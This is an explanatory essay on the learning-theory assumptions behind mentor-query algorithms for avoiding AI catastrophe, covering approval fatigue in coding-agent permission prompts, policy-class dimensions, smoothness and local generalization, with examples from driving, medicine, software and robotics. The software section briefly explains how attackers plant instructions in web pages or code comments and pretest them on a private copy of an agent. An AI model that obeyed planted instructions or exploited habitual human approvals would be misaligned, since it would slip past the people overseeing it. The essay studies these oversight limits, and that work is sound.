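Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission before running many commands. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and only about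 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had less to lose than a developer with a live database. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was replacing these prompts with an automated check. But even if developers caught four times as many dangerous commands on their own systems, they would still miss almost half.

An approval is useful only if the mentor would have refused a bad command. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and the developer approves every safe one. If the developer reads carefully and refuses every dangerous one, the risk that an approved command is dangerous falls to zero. At the testers' average refusal rate, it falls to 0.86 in 1,000, and at their rate after 50 prompts, to 0.95 in 1,000. If the developer approves everything, approval provides no information and the risk stays at 1 in 1,000.

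Habitual approval causes a further problem in the algorithm of Plaut and colleagues. The theorem requires a mentor with a fixed policy, and someone who approves whatever the agent proposes doesn't have one, because they would approve either deleting a table or keeping it. The algorithm then stores the approved action as a precedent, so the learner can take the same action without asking in any state within ε of the original. One careless approval of a deletion can therefore permit many later deletions that nobody sees. The "don't ask again" option in Claude Code works similarly, since it extends a single answer to later commands.

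The algorithm also encourages this habit. In the one-dimensional example, more than nine queries in ten are random, and most of those occur in familiar states where the agent's proposal is fine. A mentor who sees hundreds of routine questions for every dangerous one will find it hard to stay alert. Asking "What would you do here?" without showing the agent's proposal would force the mentor to think and would match the theorem better, but it would take much more of their time.

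People seem to pay more attention to questions that are rarer and more substantial. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. Many of those rejections are probably about taste or misunderstood requirements rather than danger, but they show that users are reading the plans.

Developers also change how they supervise as they gain experience. In a February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share exceeds 40% by 750 sessions. Over the same range, interruptions rise from 5% to about 9% of turns, where a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

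That may well be a better use of a developer's attention, but it replaces the theorem's query with something weaker, because a query comes before the action and an interruption usually comes after the agent has started. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, and a single command can delete a database in far less time. Watching suits errors that build up slowly and that the developer can undo, but the agent still has to ask before risking a permanent one.

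### Warnings that doctors override

Hospitals have dealt with the same problem for decades. Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, excessive doses and drugs that interact badly. Doctors typically override between about half and more than nine in ten of these warnings, depending on the hospital and the type of warning. The warnings concern the doctor's decisions, whereas a learner would ask about its own, but a treatment system that asked for confirmation would probably do so on the same screen, during the same busy shift.

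Many overrides are correct. A warning about two drugs may be useless for a patient who has taken both safely for years. Suppose 5 of every 100 warnings point to a real danger and a doctor overrides 90 of the 100. If the doctor clicks without reading, 4.5 of the 5 dangerous orders go through on average. If the doctor reads every warning, all 5 can be among the 10 orders the doctor changes. The override rate is the same in both cases, so a hospital can't use it to judge whether its mentors are paying attention. It can find out by planting errors, as in Anthropic's experiment, and could do so safely with fictional patients in a training copy of its software.

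Hospitals can also face a sudden rush of questions. A system that reads 1,000 scans a day might refer 5% of them to a radiologist, who spends six minutes on each, or five hours a day in total. If the hospital updates its scanners and half the images look unfamiliar to the system, referrals rise to 500 a day and take 50 hours, which is more than six radiologists working full days. Most of those scans can safely wait until the next morning, but the backlog grows every day until somebody retrains the system or the hospital finds more staff. In the meantime, radiologists will be under pressure to spend less than six minutes on each scan.

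## Can the mentor's behaviour be learned?

The learner can ask the mentor for help less often over time only if the mentor's past answers help predict what the mentor would do next. The theorems of Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the learner knows a policy class of finite dimension containing the mentor's policy, and that this policy stays fixed and depends only on what the learner can see.

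These requirements conflict because a larger class is more likely to contain the mentor's policy, but the learner needs more answers to identify it.

### Two ways to measure a class

Suppose a driver brakes whenever the gap to the car ahead is below some threshold, and gaps range from 0 to 1. The policy class then has one policy for each threshold.

The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of states on which its policies can produce every possible pattern of actions. For a single gap of 0.5, some thresholds make the driver brake and others don't. For gaps of 0.3 and 0.6, no threshold makes the driver brake at 0.6 but not at 0.3, so one of the four patterns is missing and the VC dimension of thresholds is 1. In the coin-toss world of the impossibility theorem, every section adds one to the dimension, so a world with 100,000 sections has a VC dimension of 100,000.

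The Littlestone dimension measures how hard the class is to learn when an opponent chooses the states. It is the number of mistakes the opponent can force the learner to make. At each step the opponent presents a state, waits for the learner's guess, and declares the other action correct. The only restriction is that some policy in the class must agree with all the answers so far. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) describes the opponent's plan as a tree, in which each state has one branch per answer and the opponent can take whichever branch makes the learner wrong. Nick Littlestone proved in 1988 that a suitable algorithm never makes more mistakes than the Littlestone dimension.

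*Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (Blanchard and Kpotufe, 2025) gives the example of a class of policies that depart from a default in at most k states. If a driver goes straight on at every junction except three or fewer, a learner that guesses "straight on" at each junction until corrected there makes at most three mistakes, however large the city is.

Thresholds have infinite Littlestone dimension, even though they seem just as simple. Suppose the opponent presents a gap of 0.5 and the learner guesses "brake". The opponent replies that the mentor wouldn't brake, so the threshold is at most 0.5. At 0.25 the learner guesses "don't brake", and the opponent replies that the mentor would. The threshold now lies between 0.25 and 0.5, so the opponent presents 0.375. Every mistake halves the interval, which is about a millionth wide after 20 mistakes. An interval of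 real numbers can always be halved again, so the opponent can force mistakes forever.

A real instrument has limited precision, so this game ends quickly. *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (Daga and Ramu, 2026) notes that with n possible thresholds the opponent can force only log₂ n mistakes, rounded down. For a sensor with 20,000 possible readings, that is 14. The paper also gives the exact number for a band, such as an alarm that should sound only between two readings. On a scale of 1,000 readings the number is 18, and doubling the readings adds two mistakes, one for each edge of the band. The infinite dimension of thresholds is therefore a poor guide to how many mistakes a learner can be forced to make on simple rules with digital scales.

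### How chance limits the opponent

The opponent's strategy depends on placing each state exactly, and smoothness rules that out. In *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021) call a distribution σ-smooth if no set of states is more than 1/σ times as likely as it would be under a uniform distribution. If σ is 0.1, a strip that covers a millionth of the range has at most a one in 100,000 chance of containing the next state. The opponent may choose a new distribution at every step, based on everything the learner has done so far, but the state is then drawn at random from that distribution. They prove that under this condition, a finite VC dimension is enough for sublinear regret.

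The two terms in Plaut and colleagues' bound, d·log T + 1/σ, come from replacing the infinite policy class with a finite list. Every policy in the class has a near-double on the list that differs from it on at most a 1/T share of the range. The learner finds a good policy on the list after a number of mistakes proportional to the logarithm of the list's length, which gives d·log T. A smooth opponent hits the region where the mentor's policy and its near-double differ with probability at most 1/(σT) per step, which adds up to 1/σ mistakes over the run. With the constants included, the bound for thresholds over a million steps is about 44 mistakes when σ is 0.1, provided the mentor reveals the right action at every step.

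If σ is one in a trillion, the same bound allows more than a trillion mistakes. But a learner that knows σ can use a finer list, whose near-doubles differ on only a σ/T share of the range. The second term then falls to 1, the first becomes d·log(T/σ), and the bound drops to about 73 mistakes. So the learner needs very little randomness, as long as its designers know a lower limit for it.

Learners can't do without smoothness altogether in the standard model, which counts mistakes. Blanchard, Shetty and Rakhlin (2026) prove in *Characterizing Online and Private Learnability under Distributional Constraints via Generalized Smoothness* that a learner can handle every class of finite VC dimension if and only if the states satisfy a looser version of smoothness. If they don't, the opponent has infinitely many separate regions and can hit each with at least some fixed probability. It can then use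 binary search to hide a threshold among those regions and cause mistakes at a constant rate.

But avoiding catastrophe can be easier than avoiding mistakes. An appendix to *Avoiding Catastrophe* by Plaut and colleagues gives an algorithm for one-dimensional states that handles thresholds even if the opponent places every state exactly. The learner divides the range into short intervals, asks the mentor once in each, and reuses the answer there. After using an interval a set number of times, it splits the interval in half and asks again in each half. Binary search then no longer helps the opponent. It crowds the states together, and local generalization makes a wrong action almost harmless when the precedent is that close.

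For a threshold on a range of length 1, a million steps and 10,000 starting intervals, this algorithm makes at most 50,000 queries and adds at most 0.04L to the risk of catastrophe. It doesn't require a known policy class. But the mentor's action can change only a limited number of times along the line, and the bound grows in proportion to the number of stretches over which the action is constant. In two dimensions the boundary between two actions is a curve, which crosses many small cells instead of one. Plaut and colleagues leave open whether finite VC dimension is enough against an exact opponent in general.

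### What a neural network does to the bound

Few people could write down a class of simple rules that contains a good driver's policy. The obvious alternative is the set of all policies that some neural network can represent, which is very broad.

Such a class has a finite VC dimension, but it grows with the network. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) shows that a network with one input and a single layer of W ReLU units has a VC dimension of exactly W + 1, so ten units can produce any pattern of two actions on some set of 11 states. For deep networks, *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and Liaw, 2017) proves an upper bound proportional to the number of weights times the number of layers times the logarithm of the number of weights. It also constructs networks that nearly reach this bound, so the bound can't be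 lowered much. For a million weights in 20 layers, the formula gives about 400 million, ignoring constant factors.

Limited precision helps here too. If a computer stores each weight in 16 bits, a network with a million weights can represent at most 2^(16 million) policies. Suppose the learner always follows the majority of the policies that have agreed with every answer so far. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of them, so the learner makes at most 16 million mistakes, even against an exact opponent. No computer could count the votes of that many policies, but the bound implies that any network with digital weights has a finite Littlestone dimension.

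The table shows how the dimension affects the guarantee. The third column assumes that the mentor reveals the right action at every step. The last column uses the query rate in *Safe Learning*. Like the earlier examples, it sets L, σ and the number of state dimensions to 1 and omits constants.

| Policy class | Dimension | Run length at which the bound on mistakes is 1% of steps | Run length at which the bound on added risk is 1 |
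|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 1 | 1,900 | 2,000 |
| Weighted sum of three measurements | 4 | 8,200 | 5 million |
| Weighted sum of 1,000 features | 1,001 | 2.9 million | 9 × 10^17 |
| Network with a million 16-bit weights | up to 16 million | 1.6 billion | 7 × 10^28 |
| Network with a billion 16-bit weights | up to 16 billion | 1.6 trillion | 7 × 10^40 |

Learning to predict the mentor may be feasible even for the smaller network. If each second of driving is a step and Waymo's fleet averages 20 mph, it completes 1.6 billion steps in a little over two weeks, though someone would have to supply the right action for each one. But the guarantee about catastrophe needs a run length that grows with the fourth power of the dimension, so it doesn't cover any run that a company could carry out with a network of realistic size.

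Prior training can shrink the class. If a company freezes a trained network and lets the learner adjust only a final weighted sum of 1,000 features, the dimension falls to 1,001. But the mentor's policy must then be a weighted sum of those features, which is a much stronger assumption than that some network could represent the policy.

A designer who can't decide how large the class should be could have the learner give half of its initial weight to the smallest class, a quarter to the next, and so on. If the mentor's policy first appears in the tenth class, this adds only about 11 to the bound on mistakes. The designer doesn't have to choose one class in advance, but the bound still includes the dimension of the tenth class, which may be large.

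### Counting what matters instead of weights

These dimensions describe the hardest mentor that a network could represent, and a real mentor may be far simpler. *Online Learning of Neural Networks* (Daniely, Mehalel and Mossel, 2025) proves bounds that don't depend on the number of weights. Each unit in its networks gives one of two outputs, depending on which side of a boundary the input falls. The paper assumes that every state is at least a distance γ, called the margin, from the boundary of each unit in the first layer. A margin has an effect similar to limited precision. For a threshold with a margin of 0.01, the opponent can force only about five mistakes.

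Their most promising result concerns mentors whose choices depend on only k directions in the input. A direction is a weighted combination of the inputs, such as a car's closing speed calculated from thousands of pixels. The learner doesn't know which directions matter, but it makes at most about (1.5/γ)^(k+2) mistakes. With a margin γ of 0.1, this bound is about 3,400 mistakes for one direction, 170 million for five and 130 trillion for ten. The bound is therefore a great improvement when the mentor's choices depend on one or two directions, but not when they depend on ten.

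Another of their bounds requires a margin at every unit in every layer, and depends on depth instead of input size. With a very generous margin of 0.5, the bound is about a thousand mistakes for two layers and four trillion for ten. Both bounds also assume that the learner knows the margin. Daniely and colleagues can remove that assumption, but the new bound is the fourth power of the better of these two, so a bound of 100 mistakes would become 100 million.

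Research on effective complexity may eventually explain why large networks learn from far fewer examples than their number of weights would suggest. Applying it to a robotaxi or a coding agent today would require measuring the margin and the number of relevant directions in the mentor's behaviour, which is unknown at the start.

### When no policy in the class fits

If the class is small enough to learn but doesn't quite contain the mentor's policy, the learner's mistakes increase gradually as the mismatch grows. Plaut and colleagues prove that the number of mistakes is at most about 1.6 times the sum of the best policy's mistakes and the logarithm of the number of policies in the class. If the best policy disagrees with the mentor on 1% of steps, the learner will disagree on no more than about 1.6% over a long run.

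The guarantee about catastrophe is more sensitive to misfit. In the earlier one-dimensional example with a million steps, the bound on added risk was 0.36L. A 1% misfit allows about 16,000 mistakes, each adding 0.001L, which raises the bound to 16L. Over 100 million steps, the bound is about 160L. The added risk per step still falls as runs get longer, but the total no longer falls.

The learner could compensate with a stricter familiarity threshold, but its queries would then grow in proportion to the number of steps. To keep the bound at L in this example, it might have to ask the mentor on about 3% of steps, however long the run. An operator might accept that rate, even though it falls short of the theorem's guarantee that the learner becomes more independent over time.

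Known results on inconsistent answers don't close the gap. Daniely and colleagues consider a mentor who usually, but not always, answers as some network would. They obtain regret of about √(M·T), where M is the bound on mistakes for a perfectly consistent mentor. If mistakes grow as √T and the familiarity threshold is as small as the query limit permits, about T^(−1/n) for n-dimensional states, then the total added risk scales as T^(1/2 − 1/n). It shrinks in one dimension, stays level in two and grows in three or more. The true total is higher, because regret leaves out the mistakes that even the best policy makes.

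The best policy can disagree with the mentor without causing harm. A driver might pass parked lorries on the left half the time and on the right half the time, at random. Every fixed policy will disagree with this driver on half of the lorries, but that is harmless if both sides are safe. Another driver might go left only on hearing a siren that the car's microphones miss. The learner's records look the same in both cases, but in the second a wrong guess could kill someone.

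This kind of hidden information weakens the proof more than the other failures do because it removes both limits on risk. No policy based only on what the learner sees can match the mentor, so enlarging the policy class doesn't help. And because states that look identical to the learner may call for opposite actions, a similar past case no longer limits the harm of a mistake.

### Driving

Narrow driving tasks fit the requirements well. A lane-keeping system could steer left or right according to a weighted sum of its distance from the centre line, its angle and its speed. The class of such policies has a VC dimension of only 4.

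Smoothness is harder to judge because it has to hold for each state given everything that came before, and a moment later the car will be almost exactly where its speed and direction would take it. If each of the three measurements is predictable to within one part in 10,000 of its range, σ is about one in a trillion. The ordinary bound is then useless, but the bound with the finer list is below 300 mistakes in a million steps, again if the mentor shows the right action every time.

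Sensor noise helps to provide this randomness. *Online Learning* (2011) compares its effect to that of a noisy communication channel that blurs the opponent's moves. But noise can also hide information from the learner. Suppose a driver brakes whenever the true gap is below 10 metres, and the car's measurement can be wrong by up to 10 centimetres. The measured gap will sometimes fall on the wrong side of the driver's threshold. If gaps are spread evenly over 50 metres, this can happen on at most 0.4% of steps, and braking should make little difference to safety in those cases. Strictly speaking, the mentor's policy is no longer in the class, but the violation is harmless.

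A remote assistant also has less hidden information than a driver in the car, because the assistant mostly sees what the car's cameras send. But a fleet has dozens of assistants, who may have different habits. Asking them questions of fact reduces this problem. Two careful people should agree on whether a school bus has its lights on, even if they disagree about how much room to leave a cyclist. The company can then write the rule for what to do next, so the learner only has to learn the answer to the question.

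City driving as a whole doesn't fit a class of dimension 4. A company that wants one policy to handle all junctions, cyclists and roadworks needs something like a large neural network, for which the bounds are vacuous.

### Medicine

Clinicians regularly act on information that never enters the record. A doctor may choose a weaker drug because the patient seems confused and lives alone, or order a scan because a relative says the patient is behaving unusually. Two patients with identical records may therefore need different treatments, and the doctor may know which treatment each one needs.

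In the 1990s, a model trained on hospital records predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Doctors had been sending the asthma patients straight to intensive care, and the model's data didn't show the extra treatment. A system that chose treatments from these predictions might have sent asthma patients home. Imitating the doctors would have avoided this error, because the system would have learned to admit these patients, but imitation fails when the reason for a decision is missing from the record.

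A hospital could estimate how much its records leave out by asking one group of clinicians to choose a treatment after seeing the patient and the record, and a second group to choose from the record alone. Clinicians in the same group will disagree to some extent. If disagreement between the groups is clearly greater, the difference is a rough measure of the information a learner would lack. Reviewers should then check how serious those cases are, since a few dangerous differences matter more than many differences of taste.

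Clinicians also differ from one another, so "the mentor" may not have a single policy. If pathologists disagree about borderline biopsies, a learner that queries whoever is on duty will receive conflicting answers about similar slides. Adding the clinician's name to the state would restore consistency, but the learner would then have to learn each clinician's policy separately.

A panel is more consistent. If each doctor independently picks the more common of two treatments 80% of the time, a majority of three picks it about 90% of the time, and a majority of five about 94%. But the hospital then needs three or five times as many opinions per query, and some inconsistency remains.

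Even a perfectly consistent panel will change its answers when guidelines change. In 2017, American heart specialists lowered the systolic reading that counts as high blood pressure from 140 to 130. The algorithm in *Safe Learning* would adapt slowly to this change. Each time a policy disagrees with the mentor on a random query, the policy's weight falls by a factor of about 2.7. If the learner had already received 500 random answers about patients between 130 and 139, the new rule would need about 500 answers under the new guideline, in the same range, to catch up with the old one. If the learner asks at random about one patient in 100, it would apply the old rule to roughly 50,000 of these patients before switching.

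A more experienced learner would take longer still. The safety check wouldn't help, because the memory would contain plenty of nearby precedents for the old answer. If a change is announced, the hospital can delete the affected answers and reset the weights. A gradual change in practice is more dangerous because nobody knows when to do this.

### Software

Some useful policies for coding agents are very simple. Suppose an agent has 200 possible commands, and the developer always allows some and always forbids the rest. There are 2^200 such policies, but their Littlestone dimension is only 200, since one answer settles each command. If the agent treats each command as unfamiliar until it has asked the developer about it, it will ask at most 200 questions and never run a forbidden command.

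A developer's real policy is unlikely to be in this class. A delete command that is harmless on a temporary folder would be disastrous on a live database. Once the policy has to account for file names, permissions and the data's purpose, the list of commands becomes a large class of programs or networks, and the agent may not be able to observe some of the relevant facts.

Software also changes quickly. A new version of a tool may give an old command a different effect, so the developer's answer has to change. If the state includes the version number, old answers remain valid for old versions, but the agent must learn each new version from scratch. Suppose it uses 50 tools, each tool changes every month, and the agent needs 100 answers to learn each new version. It will make 5,000 queries every month for as long as it runs, so the total number of queries isn't sublinear.

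An AI mentor with fixed settings and no randomness in its answers meets several of the requirements almost automatically. It can act only on the text it receives, and the agent can store that text too. A network of the same design can represent the mentor's policy exactly. If the operators own the model, they can copy it instead of learning its behaviour from queries.

Hostile text is a serious problem for the smoothness assumption, because an attacker who plants instructions in a web page or a code comment can choose every character, and there is no sensor noise. For such inputs σ is zero, so the theorem's guarantee requires a finite Littlestone dimension.

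Real attackers can also practise in private, which the mathematical opponent cannot do. In the online game, the learner sees the right answer after every mistake, so each successful trick brings it closer to the mentor's policy. An attacker with a copy of the agent can test many versions of a message on the copy, and the deployed agent learns nothing from those attempts. The limit on the deployed agent's mistakes still applies, but the attacker can choose to send it only messages that have already worked on the copy.

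## Do similar situations call for similar actions?

Even a learner that predicts its mentor well will make some mistakes. In the proofs of Plaut and colleagues, local generalization keeps each mistake small, because using the mentor's action from a nearby state raises the risk by at most L times the distance between the two states.

The mentor's actions may still change abruptly from one state to the next. Suppose braking is always safe and carrying on is fatal only when the gap to the car ahead is under 5 metres. A driver who brakes at any gap below 20 metres brakes at 19.9 metres and carries on at 20.1, but either action is safe at both gaps. Copying the driver's "carry on" can kill only if the learner takes it from a gap of 20 metres or more and uses it at a gap under 5. Those states are at least 15 metres apart, so L can be as low as 1/15 per metre. If the driver waits until the gap is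 below 5.1 metres, L has to be at least 10 per metre, which is 150 times higher. The road is equally dangerous in both cases, but the cautious driver is a better mentor because they start braking well before carrying on becomes fatal.

The assumption also follows from a more familiar one if the mentor always picks the safest action. Suppose the risk of each action changes by at most L times the distance between two states, and a learner in state s borrows the mentor's action from s′. That action is at most L times the distance riskier in s than in s′. In s′ it is at least as safe as the right action for s, because the mentor picks the safest action there. The right action for s is at most L times the distance riskier in s′ than in s. Plaut and colleagues combine these three bounds to get local generalization with a constant of 2L. The second bound fails if the mentor sometimes chooses badly.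 Copying one bad choice can then be dangerous in all the states around it, even if risks change gradually.

### An interval the learner can't find

Plaut and colleagues prove that safety is impossible without local generalization, even when states are random and the mentor is very simple. In their proof, states are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the mentor takes one action inside a single interval and another everywhere else. The class of such policies has a VC dimension of only 2, but any departure from the mentor's action is fatal.

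With a million steps and 10,000 queries, the proof divides the range into 100,000 sections, as in the coin-toss world, and picks one at random as the special interval. The learner can ask in at most a tenth of the sections, so it has at most a 10% chance of finding the special interval. Otherwise it has to guess. Using the ordinary action everywhere is fatal as soon as a state falls in the special interval, and about ten states will. Trying the special action is almost certainly fatal too, because the learner will almost certainly try it in the wrong section. The learner therefore has at most about a 10% chance of surviving. With a trillion steps and 100 million queries, the limit is about 1%.

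Local generalization rules this world out. If L were 1, each use of the ordinary action inside the special section could add at most one in 200,000 to the risk, because an ordinary state is never more than half a section away. If the learner ignored the special section, its ten or so mistakes would add about one in 20,000 to its total risk.

### A penicillin allergy

Some small differences in real domains matter enormously. Suppose a hospital describes each patient by 2,500 yes-or-no entries and scales distances so that two patients who differ in every entry are 1 apart. Straight-line distance grows with the square root of the number of differing entries, so two patients who differ in one entry are 1/√2,500, or 0.02, apart.

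One of the entries records a penicillin allergy. Suppose two patients have the same infection and differ only in that entry, and penicillin would cure the one without the allergy and certainly kill the other. The doctor gives the allergic patient a different antibiotic. If the learner instead gives that patient penicillin, following the other patient's treatment, the risk rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.02, so L is at least 50.

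The bounds on added risk and on regret are proportional to L, so both are at least fifty times larger than with an L of 1. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the bound on added risk fell below 1 after about 2,000 steps. With an L of 50, that takes about 1.5 trillion steps.

The bound on queries doesn't change, because the learner isn't given L and queries equally often whatever its value. Whether it detects the allergy depends on its familiarity threshold. With 2,500 dimensions and a million steps, the usual formula sets the threshold at 0.994, so two patients would have to differ in more than 2,470 entries to count as unfamiliar. Even if the effective dimension were only ten, the threshold would be 0.28, which allows about 200 differences. The patient's safety would then depend on whether the default algorithm had already learned the allergy rule from its random queries.

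Lowering the threshold below 0.02 would solve this problem, but then even a trivial difference in one entry would make a patient unfamiliar, so the learner would ask about everyone whose record didn't exactly match an earlier one.

It is better to change how the hospital measures distance:

| Encoding | Distance between the two patients | Smallest L the allergy allows | Largest distance between any two patients |
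|---|---|---|---|
| All entries equal, scaled | 0.02 | 50 | 1 |
| All entries equal, unscaled | 1 | 1 | 50 |
| Scaled, with the allergy entry stretched 50 times | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |

The second encoding doesn't help because it only changes the unit of measurement, like switching from metres to centimetres. L falls fifty-fold, but the space the learner has to cover with queries becomes fifty times wider in every dimension. The third encoding does help because it separates allergic patients from everyone else and leaves the other distances alone, so the learner has at most about twice as much space to cover. However, designing it requires knowing that the allergy entry matters more than the other 2,499.

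The example is deliberately extreme. Most people with a penicillin allergy on their record tolerate the drug when tested, and most real reactions aren't fatal. If ignoring the entry killed one patient in 1,000, the allergy would require an L of only 0.05. Ignoring it would still be unacceptable in a hospital, even though an L that small describes only a gradual change.

### The encoding defence

Plaut and colleagues anticipated this kind of objection. In their example, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, an encoding that treated size as one ordinary dimension might violate local generalization. They reply that under a more nuanced encoding, the two spots would not count as similar. The theorem requires only that some suitable encoding exists.

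The trouble is that a suitable encoding nearly always exists. We can build one by numbering the possible actions 1, 2, 3 and so on, and adding the number of the mentor's action to each state's description. Any two states where the mentor acts differently are then at least 1 apart. In states closer than that, the mentor acts the same way, so borrowing the action changes nothing. Local generalization therefore holds with an L of 1 in any domain where the mentor follows a fixed policy based on what the learner can see. No observation could refute the claim that such an encoding exists.

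This encoding is useless in practice, because the learner would have to know the mentor's action before it could measure the distance. But it shows that we learn very little from knowing that an encoding exists. The demanding assumption is that the learner can measure distance correctly. In the penicillin example, the learner would have to know which of the 2,500 entries can be fatal.

Plaut and colleagues accept that this is far from trivial, but argue that recognizing an unfamiliar state is easier than constructing the whole encoding. That seems plausible, since an experienced nurse may sense that something about a patient is odd without being able to say which measurement is wrong. In his research agenda, Plaut writes that the key open question is whether standard methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs in effect measure similarity in a suitable space. He also writes that smoothness assumptions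 like this one probably don't hold in every context.

To test the assumption, a company would have to choose its distance measure before looking for violations. For each pair of nearby states, testers could estimate how much extra risk comes from taking one state's action in the other, then divide that by the distance between the states. The largest ratio they find is a lower bound on L.

Testing random pairs of similar situations is a poor way to find small differences that call for different actions. If only one of a patient's 2,500 entries is dangerous to ignore, 1,000 random single-entry changes will miss it about two-thirds of the time. Changing each entry in turn is certain to find it, but takes 2,500 tests per patient. Some dangers appear only in combinations of entries, and there are about 3.1 million pairs alone.

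Near misses show a limit of smoothness conditions. A car that passes within a few centimetres of a cyclist does no damage, but a slightly different path would have killed the cyclist. Plaut remarks that any smoothness condition of this kind "will struggle" to capture two similar situations of which only one is irreparable. An encoding could place the two far apart, but a learner that treated them as unrelated could not learn from the near miss, which is informative because it was so close to a disaster.

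### Robots that touch things

Local generalization works well for a robot arm moving through empty air. If the arm starts a millimetre to the left, the same command usually makes it end about a millimetre to the left. Local generalization can fail when objects make contact. A thrown block that lands on one corner tips left or right depending on which side of the corner its centre of mass is on, and a tiny change in the throw can decide which way it tips.

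Parmar, Halm and Posa (2021), in *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics*, measured how much this hurts learning. They simulated throwing a 10-centimetre cube at the ground, varied how hard the contact was, and trained neural networks to predict the cube's motion over about a third of a second. Networks trained on 5,000 throws at the hardest setting did worse than networks trained on 50 at the softest. Hard contact also magnifies small measurement errors, so even a perfect model would have predicted less accurately. But that explained only about half of the networks' training error in single-step predictions at the hardest setting. Even at that setting, the cube sank 12 mm into the ground, so the contact was much softer than in most real collisions.

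Newer models predict contact force more accurately. *STRIDE* (2026) reports average errors of about 13% of the nominal force for a four-legged robot and 8% for a humanoid, roughly 30% lower than an earlier method's. However, L depends on the worst case.

One remedy is to tell the model whether contact is happening. *Smoothed Online Learning for Prediction in Piecewise Affine Systems* (Block, Simchowitz and Tedrake, 2023) covers systems that follow a simple rule within each of several regions but can jump at the boundaries, as a robot does when it touches something. If an opponent keeps placing states on either side of a hidden boundary, the learner's total squared error can be at least half the number of steps. If the learner could see which region each state was in, it could easily learn each region's rule separately.

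Engineers can apply the encoding defence by adding contact information to a model's input. In *Contact-Aware Neural Dynamics*, Jing, Bandi and colleagues (2026) gave a model of a robot hand a yes-or-no input for whether any fingertip is touching the object. With training on simulated and real data, this input raised the model's score for tracking a single object from 82 to 88 out of 100, and its score for several objects from 76 to 79. With simulated data alone, the input didn't improve this score. *Neural Robot Dynamics* (2025) found large prediction errors in a model whose state description left contact out. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that their input still omits the contact area and the direction of any slip, which also matter.

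If the boundary stays hidden, random noise can help by keeping most states away from it. Under the condition that Block and colleagues use, with a noise scale of 1 cm, a state has at most a 1% chance of being within 0.1 mm of any given boundary. This lets them prove that total prediction error grows sublinearly. But a 1% chance per step still allows about 10,000 such states in a million steps, which is far too many if a wrong action near the boundary can kill.

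Grasping shows why touch has to be part of the state. Two objects can look identical to a camera but need very different grips, so a camera-based encoding can place a fragile object close to a sturdy one. *SAFE* (2026) tested three ways of setting a gripper's force, making 46 attempts with each across five kinds of object. A gentle fixed grip succeeded in 72% of attempts and mostly failed by letting objects slip. A firm fixed grip succeeded in 61% and mostly failed by breaking them. A gripper that adjusted its force when it sensed slipping or cracking succeeded in 91%. Similarly, in *FORTE* (2025), a gripper that sensed both force and slip succeeded in 92% of 310 attempts, compared with 53% for a version without slip sensing.

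A grasp can also fail after it seems to have worked. In *Supermarket-6DoF* (2025), 16% of 1,500 grasps lifted the object but then failed a stability test. In *Blind Dexterous Grasping via Real2Sim2Real Tactile Policy Learning* (2026), a robot hand without vision failed in 73 of 100 attempts, and in 35 of those failures it picked the object up and then dropped it. Small errors in friction or where the fingers touched could substantially change how stable the grip was.

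However, a sudden change in motion need not be catastrophic. The system in *Reactive Slip Control in Multifingered Grasping* (2026) detected the start of a slip in about 20 milliseconds and let the object move only about 3 mm on average. If a robot can tighten its grip in time, or if dropping the object would do little harm, a grip taken from a similar situation is nearly as safe as the right one. The theorem about avoiding catastrophe could then apply even though the motion changes abruptly.

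The reward theorem's assumption is harder to satisfy because it limits changes in the whole distribution of next states. Suppose random disturbances spread an object's next position by about 5 mm. If a borrowed action shifts the object by 1 mm, the total variation distance between the two distributions is about 0.08. If the borrowed action makes the object slide 10 cm further, the distance is almost 1, even if the slide is harmless.

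There is some direct evidence that reusing actions from similar situations works. In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a robot grasp a cup by finding the most similar image in its training data and repeating the recorded movement. The training data contained one demonstration for each of 30 cup positions. In tests at those positions, the robot succeeded every time with a learned measure of similarity, but only 63% of the time when it compared raw pixels. Part of this gap may be due to speed, because the pixel comparison was about ten times slower and the delay may have spoiled some attempts. The test was also easy, since the cup and its positions were familiar and mistakes had no irreversible consequences.

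In driving, similar situations mostly call for similar actions, except at a few sharp boundaries. On a bend with a radius of 50 metres, a car can hold the road at up to about 56 km/h if the surface is wet, but only about 25 km/h on ice. Yet black ice looks much like a wet road, and the air temperature may differ by only two degrees. As with braking, a mentor's caution helps. If human drivers slow down for every bend when the temperature is below 3°C, the precedents from near-freezing wet roads will be slow, and a car that follows them on ice will be much safer.

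### Doses and contraindications

Doses usually fit local generalization well. If a child who weighs 20 kg needs 300 mg of a drug, a child who weighs 21 kg needs 315 mg. If the second child also gets 300 mg, the dose is 5% too low, which is harmless for most drugs. Many official cut-offs are harmless in the same way, because the risk changes little at the point where the doctor's action changes. Doctors stop the diabetes drug metformin when a standard measure of kidney function falls below 30, but a patient at 29 is in barely more danger than a patient at 31.

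The assumption can fail when a patient has a contraindication, a fact about the patient that makes a treatment unsafe. Sildenafil is safe for most men but can cause a fatal drop in blood pressure in a man who takes nitrates for chest pain. The records of a man who can take sildenafil safely and a man who can't may differ by only one line in a list of medicines.

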